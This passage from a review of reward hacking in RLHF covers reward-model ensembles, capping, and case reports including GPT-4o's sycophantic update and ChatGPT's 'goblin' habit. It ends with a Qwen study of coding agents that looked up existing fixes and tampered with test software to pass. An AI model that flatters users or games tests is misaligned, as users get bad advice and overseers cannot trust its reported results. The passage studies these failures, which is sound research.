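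The choice of rule matters less than it first appears. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)], averaged over the reward models' scores r

A very large β gives the average score, and a very small one gives the minimum. For normally distributed scores, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. When all the models agree, it returns their common score whatever the value of β, so no rule in this family can correct a unanimous mistake. The work is purely theoretical.

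Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with training policies on the average score of several reward models, and on that average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On real preference data, training on the hardened reward model stayed stable for longer than training on either of these. One reason may be that disagreement between reward models had a near-zero correlation with quality in ordinary responses, so penalizing it there mostly adds noise.

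Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says they require too much compute for large models during reinforcement learning and proposes a single model that predicts a range of scores. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, however, members that share most of a network will probably share more errors.

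### Capping and bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a fixed ceiling, which treats every score above 5 as 5. It reduced reward hacking, and so did a stronger KL penalty. They also tried a smooth bound:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This avoids the problem that scores fitted to comparisons have no absolute scale. A response 2 points better than the reference earns 0.88, and one 26 points better earns almost exactly 1, so an enormous scoring error adds only 0.12.

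With a 2-billion-parameter policy and a weak KL penalty, training on the raw score produced responses that beat the starting model's in only 0.1% of comparisons, after a correction for length. The win rate was 71% with the smooth bound and 61% with a single reward model made by averaging the weights of five. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%. The clipping range rises with the policy's scores, so it doesn't act as a fixed cap.

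The bound did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Like Adv-RM, it mainly kept quality high for longer. Part of the benefit may have come from steadier training rather than from blocking exploits. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards disrupt the critic, a network that some training methods use to predict future reward, and the bound helped less with a method that has no critic. One of the four base models they tested showed no clear collapse even without the bound.

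A bounded reward rules out the failure in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which requires rare outputs with unlimited rewards. But the smooth bound preserves the ranking of responses, so gibberish that outscored a good answer before will still outscore it, and best-of-n sampling would pick the same response with or without the bound.

### How the 2016 remedies have fared

Of the four remedies that bear directly on learned rewards, researchers have tested three more or less as Amodei and colleagues described them.

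- **Counterexample resistance** helps against the attacks used in training and sometimes against similar ones. Adversarial training makes reward models harder to exploit and useful training longer, but it leaves other errors in place. Weight uncertainty, which the 2016 paper suggested alongside it, has less evidence behind it than ensembles do.
- **Multiple rewards** reduce reward hacking when the models make different mistakes. The correlated failures that Amodei and colleagues warned about have proved to be the main limit, and more varied pretraining only partly removes them.
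- **Reward capping** is cheap and can prevent collapse during reinforcement learning. It limits how much a policy gains from an error without making the reward model any better at telling good outputs from bad.
- **A reward function that is itself an agent** remains untested in its original form. Adv-RM comes closest, but it replaces the human who would label the agent's discoveries with a second reward model. Its 8-billion-parameter attacker fooled a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so an agent that looks for flaws may not need to be large. Neither, by the same evidence, does a policy that exploits them.

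The 2016 list also included training a fixed reward function in advance. This protects the reward from tampering, but in the Atari experiments frozen reward models were easier to exploit than ones that kept receiving new comparisons. None of these studies tested the other five proposals, such as "trip wires", planted flaws that would reveal when an agent has started to exploit its reward.

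## Reports from training on real feedback

Developers who train on human feedback have no gold reward to compare the learned one with, so when a policy behaves badly, they have to work out why. The reward model may give high scores to outputs that the people it learned from would reject. Or it may predict those people correctly, and the fault lies in their preferences or in how the developer used their judgments. Showing the same people the outputs helps to tell these cases apart. If they dislike what the reward model scores highly, the reward model is wrong; otherwise, a more accurate one won't help. The 2016 warning was about errors in the learned reward, so flawed feedback is a different problem, even when the resulting behavior looks similar.

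### People's ratings of overoptimized summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers liked them less, contrary to the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of human labelers.

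One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, far beyond the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts reused the same misspelled phrases. The summaries were bad but still conveyed the gist of each post, unlike the gibberish that deliberate attacks produce.

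Labelers rejected summaries that the reward model favored, so this is clearly reward-model error. However, the researchers had optimized the policies unusually hard to find the point at which they would fail. Labelers preferred summaries from the best policy to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length.

A milder error remained in the later reward models. The largest one overvalued length by the labelers' standard. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether this model preferred the edited version. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

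In the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, the summarization policy mostly copied from the source text. Labelers liked this, but the researchers considered the summaries fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout the project. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

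### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

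OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

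Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If they are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or measure how much each change contributed.

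OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not detect the problem, and none of its evaluations measured sycophancy. Scores on the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

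Users approved of the agreeable answers, which suggests that the problem was flawed feedback more than reward-model error. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly, or an ensemble of such models, would also have rewarded those answers. Reward-model error may have made the problem worse, but OpenAI did not explain how it turned past ratings into a reward for new answers.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards concern the finished model. It committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an opt-in trial phase. Its first statement had promised to change the feedback itself by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

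### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger and less harmful habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a "Nerdy" response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

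OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with either word. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. Still, OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

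OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but the model's use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Reusing the model's outputs as examples in later training probably spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in that model's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

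OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to instruct the model to avoid such language in Codex, its coding tool.

The kind of fault is hard to determine because OpenAI did not disclose how it computed the reward. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on human comparisons or from a language model grading answers against a description of the personality. OpenAI also did not report whether people preferred the answers with creatures. In the Nerdy instructions, it asked for "playful use of language", and it considered a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming. The reward may therefore have been reasonable for each answer on its own. The annoyance came from repetition across conversations, which can't be detected by scoring one answer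 at a time. Whatever its source, the reward resembles the excessive value "along at least one dimension" that Amodei and colleagues warned about.

Both of OpenAI's accounts rely on internal data that outsiders can't check, and neither reports the result of repeating the training without the suspected reward. The cases are also a selected sample, because flattery and goblins are easy to notice in conversation, while a reward that made answers slightly less accurate might go unnoticed. Such accounts can show that rewards cause unwanted habits in deployed models, but not how often this happens.

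### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on reasoning tasks using fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. A program checked the final answer to each mathematics problem and ran code against test cases. A second rule rewarded the required format. The researchers decided against neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have used a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

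R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty was very weak, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest one, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point. Such a loose constraint would be risky with a reward model that is accurate only near its training data, but comparing an answer with a known solution works equally well however far the policy has moved.

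The researchers could not use rules to score the helpfulness of general answers, so they also trained two reward models for the main R1 model. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each helpfulness pair four times to determine which answer was preferred. To keep the helpfulness model from favoring answers just for being long, the researchers kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall.

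They used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Their evidence is a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

That curve has more than one possible explanation. The helpfulness reward model learned from questions that did not require complex reasoning, so it was not designed to measure programming skill. Its highest-scoring answers may have been bad, or training may have weakened an ability that the reward did not cover. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no human ratings from this run that could distinguish these explanations. Even if the answers were bad, the reward model may have accurately learned a flaw in DeepSeek-V3's preferences.

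Stopping early seems to have worked. During the final stage, which kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of general answers judged by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may have come from the reward's similarity to the test, since the researchers had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect DeepSeek-V3's preferences. But in January 2025, R1 also tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

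### How developers reward models in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe a similar division between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgment. The biggest change is that, for tasks that need judgment, many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates an answer in text, often using a rubric of written grading criteria.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning reward models that output only a number entirely. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases where they suffice. For other tasks, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and training improves its grading and its answers together. DeepSeek says that the scoring is highly robust and that the method needs few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no measurements of robustness. A policy that grades itself may also miss its own errors, and Raychev and colleagues'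 experiments showed that written evaluation does not prevent overoptimization.

Other developers have kept a mixture of rewards. GLM-5's developers combine rule-based rewards with two kinds of reward model, those that output a number and generative ones. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the first kind gives steady signals and makes training efficient but is more open to reward hacking, while generative models resist it better but vary more in their judgments. The developers also give the model examples written by skilled people, because optimizing only on model-generated text tends to make answers verbose and formulaic.

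For open-ended tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The policy's reward is an estimated win rate, a bounded score like the one Fu and colleagues tested. A length penalty counters the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues measured. The reward model still learns from preference pairs, with a loss similar to that of older reward models, so the extrapolation problem remains.

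Rubrics are meant to make the reward less crude by scoring separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking often arises because developers compress a complex goal into a single number. Separate criteria also make it easier to see what earned the reward. A policy can still satisfy them superficially, and another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), lists several countermeasures. The developers of AdvancedIF trained a dedicated grader on human annotations. DR Tulu's developers add new rules during training to penalize exploits as they appear, much as others refresh a reward model with new comparisons. In StitchCUDA, a program must run correctly as well as meet the written criteria to earn a reward.

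### Gaming the rules

Fixed rules have weaknesses too. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a formula that measures overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected by a learned reward. Tests of computer code are closer to the real goal but still cover only part of it.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba examined how coding agents pass such tests. Some agents looked up the original fix online, while others altered the tests or the software that runs them. Agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of training runs, and 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. Agents tampered with the testing software in 8.3% of runs, and 41.5% of those passed. These figures do not measure the effect of each tactic, because the team had already closed some loopholes and agents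 may tamper more often on hard tasks.

The team then added a language-model judge, which helps protect the rule-based reward by filtering out badly designed tasks, and a system that monitors how agents reach their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

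Some of the discarded tasks instead had tests that checked something unrelated to the instructions or required the program to reproduce a typo. An agent could fail such a test even if it did exactly what the instructions asked. These are mistakes in specifying the goal, comparable to flawed human feedback, and they would remain even if nobody tried to cheat.

Tests can't judge how a website looks, so the Qwen team tried grading the source code against a rubric. That judge was vulnerable to policies that exploited length. A judge that opened the site in a browser and used it was more resistant. The team concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve, and that developers must keep improving the judge too. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models support this conclusion, but the team's own evidence comes mainly from coding.

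The Qwen team also regards users as the most faithful judges, and relatively robust ones, because their reactions reflect whether the result was useful. Training on signals from users raised performance on one private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. OpenAI had a much worse experience with GPT-4o, possibly because the tasks were different. Programmers often find out quickly whether code works, whereas someone who receives flattering advice may give it a thumbs-up long before learning whether it was good.
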